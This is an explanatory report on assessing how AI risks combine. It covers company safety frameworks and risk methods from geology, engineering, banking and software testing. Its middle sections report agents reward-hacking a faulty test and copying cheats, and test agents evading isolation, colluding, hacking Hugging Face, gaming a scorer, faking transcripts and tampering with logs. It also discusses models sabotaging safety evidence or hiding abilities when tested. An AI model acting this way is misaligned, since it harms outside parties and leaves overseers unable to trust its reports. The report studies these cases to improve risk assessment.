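For now, AI is the only field in which Anthropic tests for automated research. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress became twice as fast and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason.

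OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach. That August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was about to release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also built around capability levels at which a model would need extra safeguards.

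OpenAI and Anthropic categorize dangers differently. OpenAI has a category for hacking, while Anthropic has no threshold for it. If an AI system broke into a computer network on its own initiative, OpenAI's cybersecurity testers and Anthropic's misalignment testers would each have reason to consider it part of their work.

### Where the frameworks connect dangers

Anthropic identifies one common cause, warning that if AI took over AI research, progress could become so fast that "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". A company with a year to prepare for each danger might then have a few months to prepare for all of them.

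It also recognises that one failure could weaken the defence against others. A misaligned model used inside an AI company might manipulate the training of the company's next model, or the evidence used to judge whether that model is safe. Anthropic recommends that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts consider whether AI systems have tampered with the key evidence. Tampering would affect the assessment of every danger on the list, because a false test result could hide an ability to make weapons as easily as a tendency to sabotage.

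According to the critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI links misalignment to cybersecurity, the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. The link makes sense because a disobedient model is harder to contain if it is good at hacking. But a disobedient model that is good at biology could also be dangerous, and crossing the biological threshold alone would not trigger those safeguards.

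The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the April 2026 update merged two dangers, misalignment and machine-learning research, under one heading. The same analysts are now more likely to consider both, but the change doesn't require them to study how one affects the other.

The European Union's code of practice makes companies consider whether a risk tends to compound or cascade, but it doesn't list any pairs of risks.

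None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers harm that a group of models could do together even if each would be safe alone. Anthropic plans to analyse similar models "collectively", but only to avoid writing the same analysis several times.

Anthropic assesses the danger that remains from each threat after its safeguards, then makes an overall assessment, but it doesn't specify how to combine the separate assessments into the overall one. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the overall assessment takes up less than one page out of more than 90, though the report separately discusses how AI might accelerate its own development. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the 186-page report that followed in August 2026, describes three separate threat models: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

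Careful but separate assessments of sabotage and biological weapons could both miss a misaligned model that disables the filter against weapons requests.

Outside reviewers could also miss interacting failures. When a report is under full external review, Anthropic promises to show every section to at least one reviewer, but it may divide the sections among reviewers by expertise, so a biologist might never read about sabotage.

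### Agents that copy each other's cheating

An AI agent can also behave well alone but badly in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its program expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

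When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which was labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures show how misleading it can be to test one agent and assume that the others will behave independently. Suppose four agents each make two attempts at a problem, with a 7% chance of cheating each time. The chance that all four cheat at least once is

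(1 − 0.93²)⁴ ≈ 0.0003

or about once in 3,000 times. Now suppose that they see each other's accepted work after the first attempt. The chance that at least one has cheated by then is 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%. If only one has, the chance that the other three all copy the cheat is 0.94³, or about 83%. All four therefore cheat roughly

0.25 × 0.83 ≈ 0.21

of the time, or once in five. The 7% and 94% come from slightly different set-ups, so this is only an illustration, but it would take a very large error to close the gap.

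When several agents cheat, they aren't necessarily influencing each other. The same problem may tempt all of them, which would be a common cause. To separate the two explanations, Vaid planted the same cheat in many records and changed one detail at a time. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it, compared with 68% when an extra line said that an audit had later reversed the decision. The code and the problems were the same, so the extra line must have made the difference.

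The acceptance rule could cause cheating even without a teammate's example. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without this message, agents in a team whose record was empty cheated in 4 of 68 cases. So testers could find part of what looks like a group problem by giving a single agent the instructions it would receive in a group.

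Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read each program and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so judged on its own it was more than 99% effective. But the cheats it rejected stayed in the record, where other agents could learn from them. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated themselves, although the record nearly always showed that the reviewer had rejected the cheat.

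Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed that the system had.

In a larger experiment, Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating can spread widely, but how far depends heavily on the task.

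Whether an agent copies the cheat also depends on the model. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result doesn't show that one company's models are immune.

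In a small test with a similar result, *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026), a software engineer put an approved cheat into a software project and ran the programming agent Claude Code on it 200 times. No agent copied or removed the cheat. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work rather than through the code itself. Vaid's experiments support the claim about rules, but Mawer's result could also be due to the choice of model. Even with no copying in 200 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

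All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. In a Google DeepMind study, reported in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the first cheat arose without help. An agent working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the automatic checker. The system saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the false ones, and the group soon appeared to have solved all 34 of its remaining problems. According to Vaid, some agents reported the cheating but could not stop it.

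### What could go wrong in a power grid

Cheating on a programming problem does little harm. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents two detailed scenarios of what interacting agents might do where the stakes are higher, one about an electricity network and one about welfare benefits.

In the electricity network, AI agents manage homes, trade power and help to balance the grid. A favourable weather forecast leads several trading agents to buy electricity. The price rises slightly, so agents that follow price trends buy too. Industry news services report the increase, which attracts more buyers. The price no longer reflects the cost of generating power, and it crashes when something unexpected happens, such as a power-station failure. Each agent has followed a reasonable strategy, and testing any one of them on its own would have found nothing wrong.

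The welfare scenario has a slower feedback loop. Agents acting for citizens and public authorities share their assessments of people. An early mistake about one person spreads from agent to agent, and the assessments gradually become a ranking that nobody designed and that people have trouble contesting.

Darius and colleagues sorted the dangers they found into categories, including groups of agents splitting into hostile factions and agents overusing a shared resource. They also warned about "unsafe combinations of safe components", which the companies' thresholds could easily miss because no single component is dangerous enough to reach a threshold.

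The researchers showed that such failures are conceivable and described how they could unfold. But they didn't build the systems, estimate how likely the failures are or test a remedy. Their evidence that traders follow each other in energy markets comes from crises such as the 2008 financial crash and Covid-19, and doesn't show that AI agents would do the same. They acknowledge that they haven't covered every field where such risks could arise, and they leave prevention to later work. The diagrams they invented show which agents interact but aren't yet defined precisely enough for formal analysis.

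### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks went outside the exercise and did serious damage by hacking Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI to investigate it.

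OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They seem to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs.

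The incident belongs under several headings at once:

| Kind of failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Agents broke into another company's systems |
| Misalignment | They pursued a good score in ways that OpenAI had not intended |
| Harmful cooperation | Agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together |
| Poor containment | OpenAI's barriers did not keep them apart or keep them in |
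| Unreliable evidence | Agents tried to alter logs, and 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined were fakes |

Some of these failures made others worse. Poor containment allowed the agents to cooperate, which helped them attack. The fake transcripts weakened the response, because investigators use transcripts to work out what an agent did and why.

The agents were also taking a single-domain test when this happened. A cybersecurity test can measure how well an agent hacks, but its score doesn't show whether hundreds of agents would use that skill together against an outside company. The scoring system contributed to the problem by giving the agents something to attack.

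The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that bad behaviour seems to have spread through the group, but that it is unclear how strongly the agents influenced each other. Agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged agents that were misbehaving anyway. Vaid could settle such a question by changing what agents saw, but nobody can rerun the July incident without the message board.

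If the board turned honest agents into attackers, keeping agents apart should prevent most of the harm. If they would have cheated anyway, OpenAI would also have to change how it trains them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to find out whether copies of a model colluded, which safeguards were active, and whether training had rewarded the behaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

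### Whether AI safeguards fail together

Companies often use several safeguards in case one fails, but AI safeguards can share a weakness, like the backups in one flooded room.

Dung and Mai (2025) examined this problem for alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make an AI system behave as they intend. They compared seven techniques with seven ways such techniques could fail. Their comparison helps identify shared weaknesses, but developers would need experiments to find out how often the techniques fail at the same time.

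The claims in a company's argument that its model is safe can also share a weakness. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusions about misalignment with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that knew it was being tested could hide both its abilities and its goals, which would weaken both claims at once.

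Anthropic reduces this problem by using different kinds of evidence. Its case against hidden misalignment also draws on experience with earlier models and with training designed to produce bad behaviour. A model's ability to recognise today's tests would not undermine all of this evidence equally. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which may catch mistakes but would be a poor safeguard if Claude itself is misaligned.

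Two copies of the same model don't always fail in the same way, though. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat was the same model as the agents that cheated. Its job was to judge code rather than to get its own code accepted, and this apparently made a large difference. So a company can't tell whether two safeguards will fail together just from whether they use the same model.

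Tests of models don't measure how well the people responding to a failure would cope. Officials could practise with a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through how they would respond to an imagined emergency. If the exercise involved only a misbehaving AI system, they might plan to shut it down and use telephones and paper records. Adding a power cut would make them work out whether the telephones would still work, and whether a hospital or grid operator could manage without the AI system.

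### Why test one danger at a time?

There are good reasons to test dangers separately. A specialist in infectious disease can tell whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon, which a software engineer usually can't. By setting a threshold for each danger, a company also commits in advance to what it will do if, for example, a model becomes a skilled hacker. Managers then have less room to decide after the results arrive that the skill doesn't matter.

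Results are easier to compare when a test covers one subject. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method that could get past the company's chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with outsiders' attempts on its biological-weapons filters between April 20 and September 11, 2026, and declared the goal complete in October. A goal like "understand how our risks interact" would be much harder to check.

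Testing for one danger can also rule out many combinations. If a model can't help make a biological weapon, it still can't after a thief steals it or a misaligned copy escapes. The company doesn't have to study the theft and the escape separately to know this. The reasoning works when a combination needs at least one dangerous part, but not when every part looks safe on its own, as with Vaid's agents or the electricity traders.

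In practice, it can be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI was similarly unable to rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. Both companies responded cautiously, and an uncertain threshold is still better than none. But a company that relies on judgment to assess single dangers can't reasonably refuse to assess combinations just because that requires judgment too.

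Anthropic and OpenAI each have few enough broad risk categories to consider every pair. Anthropic's four thresholds form six pairs and OpenAI's three categories form three, while Britain's 87 national risks form thousands. Each pair covers many possible events, so analysing one fully would take more than a few pages. But a company that publishes a 186-page report could discuss all of its pairs and explain which ones it chose not to test.

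Tests of interaction can also be repeatable. Vaid fixed the rules in advance, scored thousands of agents the same way, and changed one condition at a time. This is easier with harmless programming problems than with biological weapons, where a realistic test could itself be dangerous. For the easier cases, Vaid recommends that companies let agents see other agents' graded work when evaluating their most advanced models.

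## Methods for finding combinations that a list leaves out

Planners can find missing combinations by working through a list in a fixed order, so that someone has to consider each combination before rejecting it. Geologists, energy planners, engineers, bankers and software testers have all developed ways to do this.

### A box for every pair

A hazard interaction matrix is a grid with the same hazards down the side and across the top. An analyst considers each box and marks it if there is evidence that the hazard on the left could trigger the one at the top or make it more likely.

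Joel Gill and Bruce Malamud paired 21 natural hazards in a grid for *Reviewing and visualizing the interactions of natural hazards* (2014). They found published evidence for 90 interactions among the grid's 441 boxes, which include each hazard paired with itself. *Hazard interactions and interaction networks (cascades) within multi-hazard methodologies* (Gill and Malamud, 2016) reports that in 78 of these interactions, one hazard can trigger the other. In the rest, one hazard only makes the other more likely. An earthquake can do both, because it can set off landslides within minutes and weaken slopes that collapse months later. Planners have time to prepare for the later landslides, but not for the immediate ones.

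The best test of what people miss comes from Guatemala. Gill, Malamud and colleagues (2020), in *Construction of regional multi-hazard interaction frameworks, with an application to Guatemala*, filled in the same grid for that country using several kinds of evidence, and judged that 50 interactions were possible there. No single source supported more than about two-thirds of them:

| Source | Interactions it supported, out of 50 |
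|---|---|
| Scientific papers, reports and other publications | 32 |
| Interviews with 21 hazard and civil-protection professionals | 28 |
| A three-hour workshop with 16 civil-protection staff | 13 |
| 267 emergency bulletins from four months of 2010 | 9 |

Some interactions came up only in the interviews, such as flooding on the Pacific coast when high tides coincide with a build-up of river sediment.

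The workshop figure probably understates what the staff knew. Together they proposed 86 interactions, so the researchers seem to have counted only those that many staff members agreed on. Individuals proposed between 8 and 35. The 50 interactions are also the researchers' own judgment, with no independent list to check them against. The study therefore shows that several sources together find more interactions than one does, but not how many all of them missed.

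Analysts can follow a cascade through the grid by looking up each consequence as a new cause. At Lake Atitlán in Guatemala, a tropical storm can trigger a landslide, which can trigger a tsunami in the lake. Adding the risk of each consequence to existing totals can count some events twice, because a long record of tsunamis, for example, already includes the ones that earthquakes caused.

A grid of causes leaves out other kinds of combination. Gill and Malamud give the example of a volcanic eruption that coincides with a tropical storm. Neither causes the other, but ash blocks the drains and makes the flooding worse. A planner looking for compound worst cases should also check whether each pair of failures shares a cause, or whether one weakens the response to the other.

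### Striking out what can't happen

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s. Analysts choose the factors that matter and list the values each factor can take. They start with every combination of those values and remove any that contain two incompatible values. Each remaining combination is a possible scenario.

Suppose a town considers six factors with two values each: earthquake (yes or no), snowstorm (yes or no), cyberattack (yes or no), season (summer or winter), power (on or off) and roads (open or closed). These give 2⁶, or 64, combinations. Ruling out snowstorms in summer removes 16 of them.

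This makes the method efficient. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs of values to check. Each pair an analyst rules out eliminates 6,561 combinations.

Striking out a pair of conditions by mistake can remove a plausible scenario. For example, an analyst might strike out "cyberattack" with "roads blocked" because hackers don't usually block roads. That would remove a cyberattack on a snowy day, when repair crews couldn't reach the substation. Analysts should strike out a pair only if the two conditions can't occur together, not just because they see no connection between them.

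Another mistake is to treat "the emergency" as one factor, with earthquake, snowstorm and cyberattack as its three values. A factor can have only one value at a time, so no scenario could then contain two emergencies.

Even a careful analysis may leave thousands of combinations. All of them are possible, but the method doesn't rank them by likelihood or harm.

### Combinations that support themselves

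Cross-impact balance analysis narrows the set of combinations further by identifying those that would last. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001 for a study of European electricity markets and published it in 2006. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) argues that people can't reliably identify these combinations in their heads. Ten factors have 90 possible influences on each other, and about half of these typically matter, but psychological research suggests that people can keep track of about seven interacting items at most.

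The analyst lists factors and their possible states, as in morphological analysis, then scores how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every state of the other factors. Weimer-Jehle uses a seven-point scale, which can run from −3 to +3. A computer then tests every combination. For each factor, it adds up the scores that the other factors give to each state:

support for a state = sum of the scores it receives from the other factors' current states

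A combination is consistent if no factor has an alternative state with more support than its current one.

Suppose the factors are power (on or off), telephones (working or down) and repairs (fast or slow), and an expert gives these scores:

- a power cut promotes telephone failure (+2) and slow repairs (+1);
- telephone failure promotes slow repairs (+2);
- slow repairs promote a continuing power cut (+2).

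This example assumes that the good states promote each other by the same amounts, and that each state inhibits the opposite outcomes equally. If the power is off but repairs are fast, "on" has a support of +2 and "off" has −2, so this combination is inconsistent. Only two of the eight possible combinations are consistent, the one where everything works and the one where nothing does. The town could therefore get stuck in a long blackout, and the analysis finds this combination even though the expert scored only one influence at a time.

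In Weimer-Jehle's teaching example, an imaginary country has 486 possible combinations, and 10 of them are consistent. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a much larger model of the global polycrisis, in which each of ten systems can be in three to five states.

Some evidence suggests that the method finds futures that experts neglect. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied it to a widely used set of emissions scenarios that experienced scenario writers had developed for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The set's four main storylines varied widely in consistency, and futures with highly carbon-intensive development were underrepresented. Those futures weren't necessarily likely, because a combination can be consistent without being probable.

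A search for lasting combinations can also miss dangerous ones that are brief. In the town above, the analyst would discard "power off, repairs fast" as inconsistent, because the power would soon return. But that combination could describe the first night of a blackout, when a patient on a ventilator might die.

### Working down from a failure

The fault trees in the car experiments only sorted causes into branches. Engineers also use fault trees to show which failures must happen together to produce an outcome. They put the outcome they fear at the top and work down through its causes, joining them with "or" if any one is enough and with "and" if all are necessary.

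Suppose a hospital gets water from the city mains, a tank and delivery trucks. It runs dry only if all three fail:

- the mains fail if a pipe breaks *or* the city's pump loses power;
- the tank fails if it cracks *or* the hospital's pump loses power;
- the trucks fail if the road is blocked.

The engineer then lists the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest groups of failures that produce the outcome. There are four here, each with three failures. One is "city pump loses power, hospital pump loses power, road blocked".

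The engineer then does a common-cause analysis, checking each set for anything the failures share, such as a location, a power supply, a manufacturer or a maintenance crew. If both pumps are on the same electricity network, a single power cut stops both, so only two failures are needed. If a snowstorm can bring down the power lines and block the road, one event is enough.

Once a fault tree is drawn, a computer can find every minimal cut set in it, but it will miss combinations that depend on connections the tree leaves out. If nobody knows that the trucks fill up from the same mains, the engineer will count them as an independent supply. A simple fault tree also leaves out time, so it doesn't show that an eight-hour backup battery can cover a two-hour power cut but not a two-day one.

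### Starting from ruin

In an ordinary stress test, a bank chooses a bad event, such as a fall in house prices, and calculates how much it would lose. In a reverse stress test, it starts with its own failure and looks for events that could cause it. British regulators began requiring reverse stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis.

Suppose a bank would fail if it lost £9 billion, and its managers have identified four possible shocks:

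| Shock | Loss |
|---|---|
| Property crash | £6 billion |
| Cyberattack | £4 billion |
| Failure of a large borrower | £3 billion |
| Legal fine | £2 billion |

The bank can survive any one of these shocks. Working backward, the managers find three minimal combinations that would ruin it: the property crash with the cyberattack, the property crash with the borrower's failure, and the three smaller shocks together. Managers who started with the biggest shock and made it worse would miss the last combination.

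Analysts still have to judge how likely each combination is. If the large borrower is a property developer, a crash could trigger its failure, so they should examine the combination of those two events first. They should also check whether the combined loss is just the sum of the separate losses. A cyberattack that stopped the bank from selling assets during a crash might cost much more than £4 billion.

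The same approach works outside banking. A government could start with an empty fuel depot or a hospital with no staff. It doesn't have to decide beforehand which department is responsible for the danger, so this is a good way to find combinations that no department covers. However, the search has no fixed end point. Managers may stop at the first few stories that seem plausible, or reject a combination because preparing for it would be expensive.

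### Are there too many combinations?

The usual objection to these methods is that the number of combinations grows too quickly. The 24 subdomains in MIT's database of AI risks form 276 pairs, 2,024 groups of three, and almost 17 million groups of all sizes.

The number of pairs is manageable. A first look at all 276 would take 23 hours at five minutes each, and most could probably then be set aside. In Guatemala, the researchers marked about one box in nine. When they repeated the exercise for the southern highlands with 33 narrower hazards, they marked 114 of 1,089 boxes. Dangers from AI may be more closely connected than natural hazards, but if one pair in ten deserved serious study, that would leave about 28.

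An analyst could also use those pairs to search for larger groups, starting with the groups of three that contain two or more of the 28 links. If the links were scattered at random, only about 57 of the 2,024 groups of three would meet that condition.

But this shortcut would miss the loss of all three of the hospital's water sources. Losing any two does no harm, so nobody checking pairs would see a reason to check all three together. For any system with several backups, planners also need a fault tree or a reverse stress test.

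### Testing every pair in six tries

Software testers have a different answer, because they can try several factors at once. Suppose a program has ten settings, A to J, that can each be on or off. There are 1,024 combinations, but these six tests include every possible pair of values:

| Test | Settings that are on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
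| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

A set of tests like this is called a covering array. Each setting is on in three of the last five tests, and no two settings are on in the same three. Any two settings are both on in at least one test, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. Since their groups of three differ, each is also on in a test where the other is off. Both are off in test 1.

The array doesn't include every group of three. For example, A, F and J are never all on together. And if test 4 fails, the tester has to run more tests to find out what about that combination caused the failure.

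Whether pairs are enough depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied failure reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, 29% to 68% of the failures required only one factor, and 70% to 97% required at most two. None involved more than six.

This is encouraging for software testers, but there are several reasons to doubt that it applies to societies:

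- Testers can choose a program's settings and run it again thousands of times. Nobody can rerun a pandemic with the power off.
- People change their behaviour after a failure, so the same combination may have a different effect the next time.
- The study counted the factors needed to trigger a failure, not those that made its consequences severe. One broken valve may start an accident that becomes a disaster because of five other problems.
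- Failures that need many factors are rare, so some may not have happened yet.

Covering arrays are more promising for automated tests of AI agents than for emergency drills. Testers could vary, for example, which tools an agent has and whether it can see other agents' work. In a drill, though, five of the six tests above would combine six factors, and officials facing six disasters at once would learn little about any particular pair.

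### Scores that look like measurements

An interaction score of +2 is usually somebody's opinion rather than data. It isn't a probability or an amount of damage, and there is no reason to think +2 is exactly twice as strong as +1.

Small disagreements between experts can change the result. Suppose three influences on a factor have scores of +2, −1 and −2, for a total of −1. If another expert scores the first +3 and the second 0, the total becomes +1, which may make an inconsistent scenario consistent. The limitations Weimer-Jehle lists include subjectivity and the fact that the method studies "mental models of reality" rather than reality itself.

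Consistency scores are a particular problem in risk assessment. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) points out that risk assessors usually want a conservative estimate, one that may be higher than the true risk but not lower. A consistency score doesn't guarantee this. The article proposes using probabilities instead, as does *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023).

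With probabilities, an analyst can at least calculate how much the missing information matters. If two failures each have a 10% chance of happening, and nobody knows how they are connected, then

0 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ 10%

Assuming independence gives 1%, but a conservative analyst would use 10% until there was evidence for something lower. Reporting that range is less satisfying than giving a single number, but it better reflects the uncertainty. The input probabilities may themselves be guesses.

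Surveys have the same weakness. The UN's *Foresight Scenario Building Methodology* explains how the organisation built scenarios for its Global Risk Report. The UN started with the ten risks that survey answers showed to be the most interconnected, and used the same survey to choose which other risks to add to each scenario. It then turned the scenarios into inputs for a large computer model by assuming which variables would change and by how much, and experts reviewed the results. This process is a reasonable way to start a discussion, but if the people who answered the survey overlooked a connection, the computer model would not add it.

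A language model can assign a number to each of the 552 directed links among 24 categories in minutes, to two decimal places, without measuring anything. Averaging ten of its answers doesn't solve this problem, because they all come from the same model and may repeat the same mistake. Several models may also agree because they learned the same mistake from similar text.

An AI model can still help by suggesting connections, as long as someone checks them. An analyst could replace the score with one sentence explaining how the first failure would affect the second, then record the evidence and any disagreement. Gill and colleagues did something similar for Guatemala by publishing an extra grid that shows how many kinds of evidence support each interaction, so readers can tell well-documented links from guesses.

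### What each method needs, and what it leaves out

| Method | What experts have to provide | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction matrix | A list of hazards and evidence about each pair | Failures that need three or more conditions |
| Morphological analysis | Factors, their values, and which values can't coexist | Which of the remaining combinations are likely or harmful |
| Cross-impact balance | Factors, their states, and a score for each influence | Short-lived combinations, and probabilities |
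| Fault tree with common-cause analysis | Detailed knowledge of how one system works | Unknown connections, and harm outside that system |
| Reverse stress test | A definition of ruin and ideas about how it could happen | Any route that nobody thinks of |
| Covering array | A list of factors and a test that is cheap to repeat | Larger combinations, unless they add more tests |

A planner with little time could start with a matrix, because it needs the least technical knowledge. They could then use a fault tree or a reverse stress test for anything people can't do without. Cross-impact analysis takes more work and suits slow changes better than sudden emergencies.

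*Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* (Logan, Rachunok and colleagues, 2026) sorts risk methods by whether they can assess direct damage, cascades, or new behaviour that emerges as systems and people respond. Most methods in the table can assess cascades at best. They treat the connections between factors as fixed, but people may create new ones during a crisis, for example by all switching to the same backup service.

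The most serious limitation is that an analyst can fill in every box correctly and still miss combinations involving a factor that isn't on the list. The Guatemala grid covered natural hazards, so it had no box for an epidemic or an industrial accident. Gill and Malamud's broader scheme adds human activities and failures of technology but leaves out deliberate attacks, even though they mention that a bomb could break a dam and cause a flood.

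Asking people before showing them the list can help, because people tend to underrate whatever a diagram omits. In Guatemala, 17 of the 21 professionals interviewed said that human activities, such as clearing vegetation, were important to consider. The researchers then discussed these activities alongside the grid.

Records of past disasters are another source. *Common cascade risk models and how to build them* (Hill, Gibson and Pickford, 2023) reviews 13 studies that modelled the cascading effects of real natural hazards. Eight relied mainly on evidence from past events, three on simulations and two on expert interviews. Records can include factors that no expert would have thought to list, but only ones that have already occurred. In one simulation, of the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake in New Zealand, researchers left out data from after the event to avoid biasing the results. Researchers could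 test the other methods in the same way, by hiding a disaster's outcome from analysts and seeing whether they find the combination that caused it.

Planners can also make a rough estimate of how much they have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two teams search for dangerous combinations separately. If one finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then

estimated total = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

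Together the teams have found 25 combinations, so about five are probably still missing. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every combination is equally easy to find, but neither assumption is quite true. Teams with the same training will tend to find the same combinations and overlook the same ones, so the real number missing will be higher. It therefore makes sense to choose teams that differ as much as possible, such as one of engineers and one of nurses.

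## A worked check of six AI scenarios

This example shows how a planner could check a short list of AI scenarios for dangerous combinations, borrowing from the methods of geologists, engineers and bankers. It is an illustration, not a risk assessment. The answers are judgments, and specialists might change many of them.

The six scenarios are a cyberattack on power grids, an engineered pathogen, mass disinformation, loss of control over deployed AI agents, military escalation, and the sudden failure of a widely used AI model. The check has five steps:

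1. For each scenario, note what starts it, which safeguards people rely on, who responds and how long the disruption lasts.
2. For each pair, ask whether either scenario could trigger the other, and whether the two share a cause, rely on the same safeguard or need the same responders at the same time.
3. Drop any pair that has no link, or that would do no more harm together than apart.
4. Examine a group of three only if all three of its pairs survive.
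5. Imagine that a response has failed, and work backward to find what the earlier steps missed.

### Step 1: describe each scenario

| Scenario | What starts it | Main safeguards | Who responds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid attack | A hostile state or criminals | Network security, manual controls | Grid operators, cybersecurity agencies | Days without power, months of investigation |
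| Pathogen | A deliberate release or a laboratory accident | AI models' refusals, disease surveillance | Health services | A year or more |
| Disinformation | A government or political group | Platforms' filters, trusted news sources | Platforms, journalists, officials | Weeks, with lasting distrust |
| Loss of control | Agents act in ways their operators did not intend | Testing, containment, monitoring, shutdown | The AI company, its victims' security staff | Days or weeks |
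| Military escalation | An attack or accident that one side misreads | Hotlines, human approval of attacks | National leaders, armed forces | Hours to months |
| Model failure | A fault, or an order to withdraw the model | Testing, other models, manual work | The AI company, its customers' technicians | Days or weeks |

Most of the durations are guesses, but real events help with a few of them. On December 29, 2025, attackers tried to sabotage more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber-emergency team. Security software blocked the attack on the heating plant, and customers kept their heat. In August, CERT Polska (2026) revealed that the attackers had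 also targeted a second heating plant. Investigators took more than three months to analyse that attack. A planner who recorded only how long customers lost power would enter zero and miss the investigators' work, which continued well into the next year.

A safeguard's place in the table doesn't mean it works well. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises about AI and a dangerous virus, which led to proposals for better disease surveillance and early warning.

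### Steps 2 and 3: check the pairs

The six scenarios form 15 pairs. Each pair needs two trigger questions, one in each direction, and three other questions, for 75 answers in all.

| Pair | Trigger | Shared cause | Same safeguard | Same responders | Extra harm if both happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid attack, pathogen | Neither | No | No | Yes | Full hospitals lose power |
| Grid attack, disinformation | Neither | Yes | No | Yes | People ignore genuine instructions |
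| Grid attack, loss of control | Loss of control → grid attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agents attack again during repairs |
| Grid attack, escalation | Either | Yes | No | Yes | Leaders must decide with poor information |
| Grid attack, model failure | Neither | No | No | No | *Dropped:* no link |
| Pathogen, disinformation | Pathogen → disinformation | No | No | Yes | People refuse treatment and spread the disease |
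| Pathogen, loss of control | Loss of control → pathogen | No | Yes | No | Checks on human buyers may not stop an AI |
| Pathogen, escalation | Either | No | No | Yes | Rivals stop sharing medical data |
| Pathogen, model failure | Neither | Yes | No | No | *Dropped:* hospitals can use another model |
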